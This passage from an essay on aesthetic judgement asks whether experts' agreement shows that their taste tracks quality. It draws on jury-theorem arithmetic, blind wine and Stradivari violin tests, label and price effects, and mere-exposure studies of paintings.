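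Karge also shows how rarely judges must follow their leader for a large enough panel to overcome the leader's mistakes. If judges left to themselves choose the right option more often than the wrong one by a margin of Δ, the probability of following the leader must be less than Δ / (1 + Δ). Our judges are right 60 per cent of the time and wrong 40 per cent, so Δ is 0.2 and the limit is one in six. This corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.03, which is very hard to meet for judges who went to the same school.

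Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems if judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of fourteen advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about once in twenty million questions. When the hidden scores that determined whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.2, all fourteen were wrong about once in two thousand. The same arithmetic would apply to fourteen critics with the same accuracy and correlation.

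Even a very large panel can be wrong if its members share training that misleads them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem in which judges are independent once we take their common causes into account, but those causes sometimes mislead them. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the proportion of questions on which the causes favour the right answer, plus half of any on which they are neutral. Edith is good at noticing clumsy metre, but her tutor may have misled her about sonnets and ballads. If so, and if seven comparisons in ten depend on metre and three on the choice of form, a very large panel of judges like her will get about 70 per cent right and be wrong by large majorities on the rest.

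### What would agreement look like if taste were learned?

The size of a majority doesn't show whether its members are competent. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that we would expect a 60–40 split if voters were right 60 per cent of the time, but also if they were right 40 per cent of the time. We need evidence other than the vote to know which is the case.

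The reasoning about Greta's choice of ale also applies to agreement among judges. We compare how likely the judges would be to agree if their taste tracked quality with how likely they would be to agree if it were only learned. If the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1, we have learned nothing about which is true.

Suppose Daniel and Edith compare ten pairs of poems and agree every time. If each picks the better poem nine times in ten, with independent mistakes, they are both right on 81 per cent of pairs and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. They would agree just as often if they ignored quality and each tried to pick the poem their tutor would have liked, succeeding nine times in ten with independent mistakes. Their agreement is equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it can't show which is true. Adding more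 pairs or more of their classmates would not change this.

We learn much more if Daniel's school agrees with a school in another country, whose teachers have never read the same critics. If each school picks the better poem 90 per cent of the time, they should again agree on 82 per cent of pairs. If each has only a learned taste, unrelated to the other's, they should agree on 50 per cent. Each agreement therefore favours tracking by 0.82 / 0.5, or 1.64 to 1. Ten agreements in ten favour it by 1.64¹⁰, or about 140 to 1. Someone who began by thinking learned taste ten times as likely as tracking should now think tracking about fourteen times as likely.

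Each disagreement is evidence that the two schools' tastes are unrelated, because we would expect them to disagree on only 18 per cent of pairs if both track quality. Nine agreements in ten pairs favour the view that both track quality by about 31 to 1, and eight favour it by about 7 to 1. Six agreements favour unrelated tastes by about 3 to 1.

The figure of 140 to 1 assumes that the ten pairs are independent. If every pair compares a rhymed poem with an unrhymed one, and both schools happen to teach that poems should rhyme, the schools will agree ten times because of a single coincidence. Those ten agreements are little more evidence than one. The pairs should therefore differ in many ways, and some should compare two poems of the same kind.

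The schools must also be independent of each other. Two conservatories on different continents may both have hired their first teachers from Vienna, in which case their agreement may reflect only what people in Vienna liked.

Even schools with no common history may share perceptual biases, because their students are all human, and these biases are harder to rule out than a common history. If people everywhere tend to prefer the slightly louder of two recordings, two schools of music critics might agree for that reason, although neither teaches its students to prefer louder recordings. If shared biases would make the schools agree on 70 per cent of pairs, ten agreements in ten favour tracking quality over shared bias by only about 5 to 1. If shared biases would make them agree on 82 per cent, the ten agreements don't favour either explanation.

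We can remove a bias we know about, for instance by playing both recordings at the same volume. For biases we don't know about, we could ask beginners in both countries to judge the same pairs. If the beginners agree with each other as often as the experts do, and make the same choices, the experts' agreement probably owes little to expertise. If the beginners choose roughly at random while the experts of both schools agree, a bias that everyone starts with is a poor explanation for the experts' agreement. The experts might still share a bias that appears only after years of close listening to music of any kind.

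On the dispositional account, quality is a power to please suitably placed judges, so some of these shared tendencies may not be biases. If people everywhere come to love a certain kind of melody once they can follow it, that may be all it means for the melody to be good. But the same wouldn't be true of the preference for the louder recording, since critics would presumably drop it if they learned that only the volume differed.

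### Four predictions

Besides counting how often judges agree, we can change the conditions under which people form or report a preference, because tracking quality and learned taste should then lead to different results.

If Edith prefers famous poets because they are famous, her preference should disappear when we hide the names and follow the names when we swap them. If she is responding to the poems, her preference should survive both changes. But a learned taste for sonnets would survive too, because she can see that an unsigned poem has fourteen lines, so hiding names is a poor test for learned taste even though it is a good one for snobbery.

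Repeated exposure to bad work is a better test for adaptation. Suppose one group reads good poems every day for a month and another reads bad ones, with no teacher to praise either. If familiarity alone produces liking, both groups should come to like their poems more, by about the same amount. If people also respond to quality, liking should increase more among the readers of good poems, and the readers of bad ones may even grow tired of faults they had missed at first. To get bad poems without relying on the critics whose taste is in doubt, the experimenters could take poems that many readers love and damage them by breaking the metre or replacing exact words with vague ones.

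Comparing judges who were trained differently tests most directly whether their taste is learned. If we assigned students at random to two tutors, one who praised sonnets and one who praised ballads, students whose taste was purely learned would come to prefer the form their tutor praised. Students whose taste tracked quality would judge the same poems similarly whichever tutor they had. The assignment has to be random because students who already love sonnets might otherwise choose the tutor who praises them.

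Finally, some verdicts can be checked against later outcomes. Editors could rank a hundred unsigned manuscripts, and we could see which ones people still read fifty years later. The ranking should predict survival better than chance if the editors' taste tracks quality and good books tend to last, but not if their taste is only learned and later readers don't share it. The ranking would have to stay secret so that the editors couldn't help their favourites last. Even a secret ranking might predict survival without tracking quality, if the editors had learned to recognize what the next generation's teachers would praise.

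## Experiments that hide or change what judges are told

Experiments that hide or falsify what people are told about poems, wine, violins, paintings and pop songs support several different claims, though people often take the results as proof that expertise is a sham. One claim is that labels change how much people enjoy a thing. Another is that experts can't pick out the prestigious item, such as the Stradivari among several violins, unless somebody tells them which it is. Neither of these implies the much more damaging claim that experts have no stable ranking once the labels are gone, which would mean that their choices hardly depend on the objects at all.

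### False prices and real pleasure

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues gave volunteers sips of wine in a brain scanner and told them a price for each. The volunteers thought they were tasting five wines, but there were only three. According to the Sun Journal, the researchers sometimes presented a $5 wine as a $45 one and a $90 wine as a $10 one. A $35 wine always carried its true price.

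The volunteers liked the same wine more when they thought it cost more. The stated price had a correlation of 0.59 with their pleasantness ratings. Eight weeks later, they tasted the wines again without prices and rated them about equally pleasant.

Plassmann and colleagues raise the concern that the volunteers may have guessed what the experimenters expected and answered accordingly. In the scans, activity in a brain region usually associated with pleasure also rose with the stated price, though the volunteers' ratings of the flavour's intensity did not. This suggests that the price changed their enjoyment as well as their answers, but the activity might reflect only the pleasure they expected.

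*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which one group learned before drinking that their beer contained vinegar, and another learned this after drinking but before rating it. Those who knew in advance gave lower ratings on average. Both groups knew about the vinegar when they rated the beer, so the difference probably arose while they were drinking.

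Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the wine experiment with 30 participants and added a blind tasting a week later. Participants gave identical wines an average of 4.2 when the price was €3, 5.2 when it was €18, and 5.0 in the blind tasting. Compared with the blind tasting, the low price reduced ratings by 0.8 points, while the high price raised them by only 0.2. Whether participants had to pay for what they drank made no difference. The replication succeeded but was not fully independent, since Plassmann worked on both studies. Neither study compared trained drinkers with untrained ones.

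A taster can have a stable ranking and still show label effects this large. Suppose Greta, tasting blind, always gives one wine 5.5 and another 5.0. If prices affect her as they affected the average participant, a €3 tag on the better wine lowers its score to about 4.7, and an €18 tag on the worse one raises its score to about 5.2. The tags reverse her preference, but she returns to her original ranking when she tastes blind again.

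A label can also affect people's judgments without any snobbery. According to Caltech's announcement of the Plassmann study, most people correctly believe that price and quality go together, so the brain naturally takes price into account. Greta might take it into account even when she is drinking alone with nobody to impress.

Baba Shiv, one of Plassmann's co-authors, went further in a Stanford University announcement, saying that price "can actually affect real quality". He seems to mean the quality of the drinker's experience. A hedonist like Mill could agree that the extra pleasure is real. But the drinker is enjoying the wine together with its price, and that pleasure gives us no reason to think the wine is better than the identical wine in the next glass.

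Training doesn't make people immune to labels. In *The Colors of Odors* (2001), Gil Morrot, Frédéric Brochet and Denis Dubourdieu dyed a white wine red and asked wine students in Bordeaux to describe its smell. The students largely used words they had used for a real red wine. They had learned what red wines usually smell of, and the false colour led them to apply that knowledge to a white wine. However, the students gave descriptions, not preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have ranked wines badly.

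Other people's choices can also work as a label. In the song-download experiments that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, other listeners' choices had a stronger effect when the website listed songs by popularity. With that ordering, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict.

Salganik and Watts later reversed the popularity figures, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the songs that people had liked best when choosing alone eventually rose back up the rankings. The listeners were ordinary visitors to a website, so the experiments show how a work can become famous but very little about how critics judge it.

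### Picking out the Stradivari

Almost all well-known violin soloists since the early 1800s have played instruments by Antonio Stradivari or Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" of Cremona, Italy. Many players believe these violins sound better than any new one. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues tested this belief in 2010 on 21 experienced violinists at an international competition in Indianapolis (*Preferences among old and new violins*). The violinists compared three new violins with two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. The old instruments were worth about $10 million together, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones.

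The violinists wore darkened goggles in a dim hotel room, and the researchers put scent under each chinrest to cover the smell of old wood or varnish. The researcher who handed them the violins also wore goggles. After 20 minutes with all six, each violinist chose one to take home and guessed where it came from. Of the 17 who answered, seven said they had no idea, seven guessed wrong and three guessed right.

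Players complained about the hotel room. One distinguished violinist said, "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot," National Geographic reports. Another critic, the soloist Hugues Borsarello, rang Claudia Fritz and offered to help design a better experiment, according to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*. This led to *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), in which ten renowned soloists each spent 75 minutes with twelve violins in a rehearsal room and another 75 minutes with them in a 300-seat concert hall near Paris. They used their own bows, could compare the violins with their own, and could ask a trusted listener for advice in the hall. When asked to guess whether violins were old or new, the soloists were right about half the time.

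Listeners did no better. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues asked an audience of players, violin makers and other experienced listeners to judge the age of seven violins, each played by a different soloist with an orchestra. The 39 listeners who answered every question got 122 of 273 guesses right (44.7 per cent).

These listeners weren't simply guessing at random on every violin. According to Joseph Curtin Studios, about 84 per cent of the audience thought the first violin was new, when it was old, and about 76 per cent thought the second was old, when it was new. Such large majorities suggest that the listeners heard something similar in each performance and shared a mistaken idea of what it meant. This is what we would expect from a correlated error. (They may have been responding to the player or the music as much as to the violin.)

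Curtin makes violins for a living, and another member of the team works for a company that makes strings, so they had some interest in new instruments doing well. But according to National Geographic, three of the 2014 team's seven members own and play old Italian violins, which gave them the opposite interest.

*Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014) raises another objection by calling the soloists' age test a "30-second guessing game". The soloists might have done better with more time, but the Indianapolis violinists had much longer before they guessed, and there is little sign that the extra time helped them.

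A violinist can identify a Stradivari by its sound only if some differences in sound go with a violin's age, and she can hear those differences and knows which they are. She doesn't need that knowledge to decide which violin she likes best. Similarly, an editor might consistently rank six novels without being able to guess which had won prizes.

Suppose every violinist on a panel ranks six violins in the same order, and would do so again tomorrow. From best to worst, the violins are new, old, new, old, old, new. The violinists all believe that old violins sound better, so they guess that the top three are old and the bottom three are new, and they get only two of the six right. Their mistake is about old violins in general, and it doesn't show that they are bad judges of these six.

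Pacific Standard's *Study Casts Doubt on Superiority of Stradivarius Violins* reports that seven of the Paris soloists believed old violins generally have more colour and character and a sweeter sound than new ones. Yet on average the soloists rated their favourite new violins at least as highly for timbre as their favourite old ones. They apparently had a mistaken belief about old violins that didn't determine what they liked when they couldn't see the instruments.

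### Rankings without labels

In Paris, six of the ten soloists chose a new violin to replace their own for an imaginary concert tour. Four soloists liked the same new violin best, and three liked the same Stradivari best. But four soloists rejected that Stradivari outright, and at least two rejected even the most popular violins. The soloists agreed more than they would have by chance, but their tastes clearly differed.

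An experiment in New York gives better evidence of agreement. Fritz and colleagues had two soloists play three new violins and three by Stradivari behind a screen for 82 listeners, pairing each new violin with each old one. For one soloist, half the listeners said which violins they preferred while the other half judged how well the violins projected in the hall, and then the groups swapped tasks. The listeners clearly preferred the new violins, and the soloists' preferences agreed with theirs almost 90 per cent of the time. This is hard to explain if experienced players can't rank violins without labels. But the soloists' and listeners' preferences were not fully independent, since a soloist might play better on a violin she likes.

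The audience may also have preferred louder violins. The new violins projected better, and people generally preferred violins that projected well. In *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* (2021), Su, Chen and colleagues question live blind tests, partly because the tests don't match the instruments' loudness and partly because listeners forget the first violin while hearing the second. They say that listeners have favoured Stradivari in blind tests that used recordings and let them switch freely between violins.

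This is a reasonable objection to the claim that new violins have a more beautiful tone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they are better for a soloist, who has to be heard over an orchestra. Loudness probably doesn't explain every choice. The New York listeners gave 548 explanations of their preferences, and only 158 had anything to do with projection. In some of those, listeners said they preferred the quieter violin for its tone.

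Old violins can also win. In a double-blind test, about 70 violin makers from the Cremona area compared the timbre of simple scales, and their preferences converged on one Stradivari. Together, these trials give little reason to believe that old violins are better or worse as a class, but they suggest that trained people can agree about individual instruments without knowing what they are.

The Indianapolis experiment contains the best evidence on the other side. Before choosing a violin to take home, each violinist compared ten pairs, playing each violin for a minute. The researchers gave them one pair twice without telling them. Only 11 of the 21 violinists made the same choice both times, about as many as we would expect from coin tosses.

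With so few violinists, the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 74 per cent. Fritz and colleagues also offer two explanations that would hold even if the violinists could rank violins. The paired violins may have been about equally good, in which case even an excellent judge who had to pick one would do so at random, or a minute may have been too short. The violinists did show clearer preferences when they had 20 minutes and could move freely between the instruments. Eight chose the same new violin to take home and nobody named it as their least favourite, while six named the same Stradivari as their least favourite. Even so, four of the six violins were the favourite of one player and the least favourite of another.

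The results for wine are less encouraging for experts. Goldstein and colleagues analysed 6,175 ratings that 506 volunteers gave to 523 wines in 17 blind tastings. The wines cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people serving them knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great before discussing it, and could not change their ratings afterwards. About 12 per cent of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

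Untrained drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. The statistical model predicts that if one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained drinkers would rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale, while trained drinkers would rate it about seven points higher. The difference between the two groups is fairly well supported (p = 0.015), but the trained drinkers' preference for expensive wine might be due to chance (p = 0.095). Price and training together explain only about half of one per cent of the variation in ratings.

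If trained drinkers really prefer expensive wines when the price is hidden, they must be responding to something in the wine, possibly its quality. But Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. If a course teaches people to like what influential critics like, and those critics help set prices, then trained drinkers will prefer expensive wines whether or not the wines are better. Goldstein and colleagues also ask whether the experts acquired their taste or always had unusual palates, which might be why they took a course. They can't tell, because nobody assigned the training at random.

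Their data also don't show whether an individual expert ranks wines consistently. Testing that would involve serving experts the same wine twice, as some wine competitions have done.

Experiments on ordinary drinkers can hide agreement among the people who can taste a difference. Goldstein and colleagues describe a test by Roman Weil, who poured a wine from a good year and one from a bad year into three glasses and asked people which glass was different. They were right 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Only about half of those who chose correctly preferred the good year, but most of them had probably guessed. If 12 people in 100 can taste the difference and the other 88 guess, about 29 of the guessers will also be right, making 41 in all. The lucky guessers' preferences should split about evenly, and the few people who could taste the difference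 might have agreed with each other completely.

The literary critic I. A. Richards found a similar mix of competent and incompetent judges among readers of poetry. In the 1920s he handed out unsigned poems at Cambridge, mostly to students of English, and collected their written comments a week later. He published many of the comments in *Practical Criticism* (1929). The readers disagreed sharply. Many dismissed poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins, while poems by much less admired writers won warm praise.

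Richards thought that many of his readers had failed to work out the plain sense of the poems, and that others had responded to private memories a poem stirred up or had reacted in a stock way to its subject. Someone who doesn't understand what a poem says is not a competent judge of it by Mill's standards. So the experiment gives us good reason to doubt that a literary education guarantees competence, but we can't tell from it whether readers who understood the poems would have agreed. Richards also had no comparison group that saw the poets' names, and he chose which comments to print, so we can't measure how much difference the names would have made.

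Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner made this sort of comparison with paintings in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011). They showed art students and other students pairs of similar-looking abstract paintings, one by a recognized artist and the other by a child or an animal such as a chimpanzee or an elephant. The students said which painting they liked more and which they thought was the better work. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had reversed labels, so that the artist's painting was attributed to a child or an animal.

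Overall, the students preferred the artists' paintings and judged them better more often than expected by chance, even when the labels were reversed. This is good evidence that their ranking depended on the paintings. But telling an artist's work from an elephant's is an easy test of expertise, and students who pass it might still be unable to tell a great abstract painting from a competent imitation.

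Art students *liked* the artists' paintings more often than the other students did, but they were no more likely to *judge* them to be better. Perhaps art school had taught them to enjoy what most people can already recognize as good. It may instead have taught them to like a certain style without making them better judges of it, or perhaps people who already like such paintings are more likely to study art. In any of these cases, an art student's stronger preference would not be a sign of better judgment.

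### What a blind test leaves out

Many philosophers think that blind tests are unfair to experts because they hide information that a good judge ought to use. Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) gives the best-known argument for this view. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes works called guernicas, which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces that stick out from the wall, some in jagged peaks and others in gentle waves. People in that society would probably find Picasso's flat version cold and lifeless, while we find it violent because we see it as a painting and expect paintings to be flat.

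Both groups see the same colours and shapes but respond differently because they compare the work with different things. Walton argues that some categories are correct for a work, partly because of what the artist intended and what categories existed in the artist's society. If he is right, someone who knows nothing about a work's origin may misjudge it even with perfect eyesight.

Douglas Burnham and Ole Skilleås defend a similar view of wine in *The Aesthetics of Wine* (2012). A harsh young red might be a bad wine to drink tonight but an excellent example of a wine meant for keeping. An expert who knows it is meant for keeping can allow for the harshness. Goldstein's tasters knew only the colour, so the trained ones could not use much of what they had learned. Their blind ratings may therefore understate how well they can judge wine in normal conditions.

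This defence is convincing for information about what kind of thing we are judging, but much less convincing for price and fame. Greta may need to know that a beer is a stout before she can say whether it is a good one, but she doesn't need to know that it won a medal. An experimenter can easily respect this difference by telling all the judges that the ten beers are stouts and hiding everything else.

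The violin trials already came close to this. The players knew they were trying violins and knew what a soloist needs from one. The soloists believed that old violins *sound* better, and the goggles didn't stop anybody from hearing them. Someone might insist that we should hear a Stradivari *as* a Stradivari, with its three centuries of history in mind. That history may be a good reason to treasure the violin, but the soloists' belief was about its sound.

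Origin could matter in another way if part of a work's quality lies in what its maker achieved. The philosopher Denis Dutton argued that a forgery misrepresents an achievement. If we admire a pianist's speed on a recording and then learn that an engineer speeded up the tape, we are right to think less of the performance, although the recording sounds the same. Similarly, painting in Vermeer's manner in the 1930s was a different achievement from inventing it in the 1660s. The critics who admired van Meegeren's false Vermeer would then have had a good reason to lower their opinion of it. But many of them had also praised how beautiful it looked, and its looks hadn't changed. (The same question arises in blind comparisons of human and AI writing, where readers may disagree about whether it matters who or what produced the text.)

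Experts could use this defence to explain away any embarrassing result by saying afterwards that the test had hidden something important. To use it fairly, they should say in advance which facts they need and why. We could then give those facts to one group of experts and not to another. If the facts help people appreciate the wine, experts from unrelated schools should agree more about which wine is better when they have them. A price tag might also make them agree more, so we should test price separately, for instance by putting a high price on the worse of two similar wines. If experts still prefer the wine with the higher price, their agreement reflects the price and is very weak evidence of the wine's quality.

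## Experiments on repeated exposure and training

An experimenter can hide a painting's price and the painter's name, but can't undo the judge's past exposure to that painting or others like it. An art student who prefers an artist's abstract painting to a chimpanzee's has probably seen far more abstract art by people than by chimpanzees. If people come to like whatever they see often, her preference could be stable and free of snobbery and still have nothing to do with quality.

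### Liking what is familiar

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) begins with a news story about a student who attended a speech class in Oregon for two months inside a big black bag. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. Robert Zajonc, a social psychologist, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to make people like it more. By "mere" exposure he meant only that a person can perceive the thing. Nobody has to praise it or offer a reward. Psychologists now call this the mere exposure effect.

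Some of Zajonc's evidence came from counts of words in print. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word that most students chose was the more common one. But this doesn't show that frequency causes liking, since people may write more about things they already like.

His experiments avoid this problem because he decided how often people saw each item. The items included nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols, which people saw up to 25 times. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, liking usually rises most steeply over the first few exposures and then levels off. A nonsense word presumably has no hidden merit for people to discover with repetition, so familiarity is the better explanation for the increase in liking.

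This effect could help produce a canon, the set of works a culture esteems most, even if those works were no better than others. Suppose two paintings are equally good, but a museum happens to buy the first, and its postcards make that painting more familiar. If 59 people in 100 now prefer it, every editor who has room for one picture and wants to please most readers will print that one. The other 41 people have no influence on the choice, so a small difference in liking becomes a very large difference in fame.

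### Cutting's Impressionists

In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003), the psychologist James Cutting looked for this effect outside the laboratory. He started with the pictures collected by Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his Impressionist friends' work and left it to the French state. Cutting matched 66 of these with 66 other pictures, each by the same artist as its partner and similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found the 132 pictures 4,232 times in 980 books. Cutting used these counts to estimate how likely people were to have seen each picture.

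He showed the pairs to 166 students and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the one that appeared in more books 59 per cent of the time, although they said they recognized fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. The preference was the same for students who had taken an art history course and those who had not.

Another possible explanation is that books reproduce better paintings more often and the students could see which were better. Cutting writes that he doesn't believe this "for a moment" and offers two further results to support his own explanation.

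Children aged six to nine chose the more frequently reproduced picture only 51 per cent of the time. Cutting thinks they had not yet seen enough Impressionist art for exposure to affect them. But they may also have been too young to appreciate what makes one Impressionist painting better than another. They seemed to like bright colours, and Mill would probably not have counted them as competent judges. We would therefore expect this result on either explanation.

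The other result is much stronger. Over 21 lectures, Cutting showed a new class pictures from 51 of the pairs, for about two seconds each and without comment. The students could see the less reproduced picture in each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At a later lecture, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They picked the more reproduced one 48 per cent of the time, while the earlier class had picked it 57 per cent of the time for the same pairs.

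A few seconds of extra exposure apparently removed the advantage of the more famous pictures. If the students had been judging quality alone, the extra showings should have made no difference. But Cutting's comparison class had taken the course two years earlier, and he didn't assign students to the two classes at random. He also had no class that saw the more famous picture four times and its partner once, so he couldn't check whether extra exposure works equally well in both directions.

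Even if exposure caused the change, quality may also have influenced the students' preferences. Cutting concedes this but prefers to explain the results by exposure alone because that requires only one process. His choice of paintings makes it hard to tell whether quality mattered. All were by established painters, and he matched each pair closely, so many pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. Familiarity could easily determine which of two good Monets students prefer, even if it could not make them prefer a bad painting to a Monet.

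Most of Cutting's students were also beginners. Since liking levels off with repeated exposure, an expert who has seen one Monet 200 times and another 300 times may have little reason to favour the second. The effect is a more serious worry when an expert knows one tradition intimately and another hardly at all. (The same could be true of people who spend months comparing AI answers written in one style.)

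Other lecture-room evidence supports the basic effect. Stafford (2012) put test items into psychology lectures and asked more than 200 students about their preferences weeks later. The students preferred items they had seen before, whether or not they recognized them. Unlike Cutting, Stafford found a stronger preference for items they recognized, so knowing that an item was familiar may have influenced some students in addition to the exposure itself.

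In everyday life, liking can also affect exposure. *Familiarity and Liking* distinguishes things that are prevalent partly because they are popular from those whose prevalence doesn't depend on popularity. The prevalence of paintings in books seems to depend partly on popularity, since publishers have a reason to print what readers enjoy. So how often a painting appeared in the library books Cutting counted could reflect the public's taste as well as shape it, which is another reason to rely more on his classroom study.

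### Kinkade and Millais

All of Cutting's paintings were widely thought to be good, so his results couldn't show whether people would also come to like bad ones. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*. For the bad art, they used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". For comparison, they used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter.

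The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* describes an experiment with more than 100 students. During classes, the experimental group saw some paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups later rated how much they liked each painting.

The control group showed how much students liked the paintings without earlier exposure. The Millais paintings provided another check, because students who were merely annoyed by the interruptions to their classes should have come to like Millais less too.

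Exposure reduced liking for the Kinkades but not for the Millais landscapes. It is less clear whether liking for Millais rose. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, said in the university's announcement that it did, but Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, claim only that it did not fall.

The fall in liking refutes the view that people will come to like any picture if they see it often. Meskin and colleagues also conclude that the effect of exposure depends on a work's value. On their view, repeated looking gives people more chances to notice what is good or bad in a painting. A student might be charmed at first by the glowing windows of a cottage but find them mechanical by the fifth viewing.

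This explanation is plausible, but the students may have become bored. Psychologists have reported that liking can rise with familiarity, fall with it, or rise and then fall. If Kinkade's pictures are simpler than Millais's or more like one another, people might tire of them sooner. Hume thought that good works keep pleasing people, so such boredom could be a sign of lower quality. But people can also tire of good things, as when a very good joke stops being funny by the third hearing.

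Perhaps the students disliked the Kinkades from the start, and repeated exposure strengthened the dislike. Earlier research gives this idea only mixed support. Cutting cites work by Philip Brickman and colleagues in which the effect of exposure depended on whether people's first response was favourable. But in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* (1974), Zajonc, Markus and Wilson found that with repeated exposure people responded more favourably even to things they had first viewed negatively, unless something unpleasant accompanied every showing. Meskin and colleagues also argue that the paintings they used were not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean.

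Learned taste could also explain the result. University students may have learned that sentimental cottages are kitsch. They might need a few looks to recognize a Kinkade as kitsch, and like it less once they do. They would then be applying a learned standard rather than discovering a fault in the painting. The experimenters could test for this by repeating the study with people who have had little contact with critics' views of kitsch.

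The result is also limited because the study used only two artists. Kinkade and Millais differ in period, colour and style as well as reputation, and any of these differences might explain why students responded differently to them. Calling one artist good and the other bad also relies on critics, whose judgment is in question here. Still, the critics didn't control how the students' ratings would change. If the critics' low opinion of Kinkade were only a fashion that the students didn't share, it would be surprising if the students moved towards it after seeing the paintings a few times without commentary.

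Based on their result, Meskin and colleagues suggest a "rough and ready" test, which is that a work is probably bad if repeated exposure makes people like it less. They describe using something like this test themselves when choosing material for follow-up experiments. They had thought Armen Eloyan's paintings might serve as bad art, but after a while they came to like the paintings, so they didn't use them.

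This is a sensible way to use the test if we already trust it, but not if we are trying to check it. If researchers discard every supposedly bad painter whose work people come to like, the remaining painters will tend to be those whose work people come to dislike. The next experiment could then seem to confirm the test because of how the researchers chose the pictures. They should settle the list of good and bad works before anyone finds out how exposure affects people's liking for them.

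The planned online follow-ups don't seem to have led to a published replication with a wider range of bad artists. In a later summary in *Bad Art*, Meskin says only that exposure "may decrease liking", which is about the right degree of confidence. The experiment is good evidence that familiarity doesn't fully explain taste, but much weaker evidence that people's changing preferences track quality.

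### What training changes

An experimenter can alter good paintings instead of choosing a bad artist. Hekkert and van Wieringen (1996) took twelve post-Impressionist paintings and varied whether each was figurative or abstract and whether it was in colour or black and white, which gave 48 pictures. Three groups of twenty people, with different levels of expertise in art, rated the pictures on several scales, including how much they liked them.

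Making a picture abstract or removing its colour made people like it less, but the effect was smaller among people with more expertise. We might have expected a larger effect among experts, since they should be quicker to notice damage to a good painting. Hekkert and van Wieringen interpret the result as evidence that artistic training changes taste.

Experts may have noticed more of what remained in the paintings without colour. Someone who has learned to see how a painter balances shapes can still enjoy the balance in black and white, while a beginner may miss the colour and find little else to enjoy. If so, training improved the experts' appreciation. A better ability to detect changes can't explain the result alone, because nobody needs training to notice that a painting has lost its colour.

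The experts may instead have become used to such pictures. They had probably seen many abstract paintings and many black-and-white reproductions in books, so the altered versions may have looked less strange to them. Or perhaps people who already cared less about colour and realistic subjects were more likely to study art. Hekkert and van Wieringen compared people who already had different levels of expertise, so we can't tell from their results which of these happened.

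Ratings of how much experts liked each picture don't show what they valued in it. For *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders* (1996), the same two psychologists asked professional experts and interested non-experts to rate young artists' work separately for originality, craftsmanship and quality. Separate ratings can show whether two people see different things in a painting or see the same things and value them differently. For example, they may agree that a painting is original and carelessly made but disagree about whether it is good.

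Training can improve people's ability to discriminate between things without improving their ability to evaluate them. Discriminating means telling that two things differ, or identifying how they differ, while evaluating means judging that one is better.

In one experiment, described on the Leiden Psychology Blog, people looked at 50 landscapes by the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Jan van Goyen, then at 50 others, half by Van Goyen and half by painters around him. According to the blog, people can learn to recognize a style through exposure alone. They could presumably learn to recognize Kinkade's style in the same way without becoming better judges of whether his paintings are good.

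Research on music and wine also gives better evidence about discrimination than about evaluation. Christophe Micheyl and colleagues reported in 2006 that trained musicians could hear smaller differences in pitch than non-musicians, but non-musicians could catch up with practice. Mats Bende and Steven Nordin reported in 1997 that professional wine tasters were better than other people at telling certain smells apart, but not at detecting a very faint smell. Neither result shows whether the trained people were better at choosing good music or wine.

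Goldstein and colleagues measured how much people liked the wines in their blind tastings, but they couldn't tell whether wine courses had changed people's liking, let alone whether the courses had taught them to notice more in the wine or to value different things.

Suppose Julia and Karl compare two wines that are identical except that one tastes slightly more of oak. Julia likes oak and Karl dislikes it. At first, each notices the difference on 20 per cent of trials and guesses on the rest. Julia therefore chooses the oakier wine 60 per cent of the time (the 20 per cent when she notices, plus half of the other 80), and Karl chooses it 40 per cent.

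Julia and Karl take a course, after which each notices the difference in oak between two wines on 80 per cent of trials. Julia now chooses the oakier wine 90 per cent of the time and Karl only 10 per cent. If the oak makes the wine better, the course has made Julia much more likely to choose the better wine and Karl much less likely to, although both improved equally at telling the wines apart.

### Rival trainings

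We could test whether training improves evaluation by randomly assigning beginners to study rival traditions and then asking them to judge works from a third. If we tested them only on works from the traditions they had studied, each group might simply prefer what its teachers had praised.

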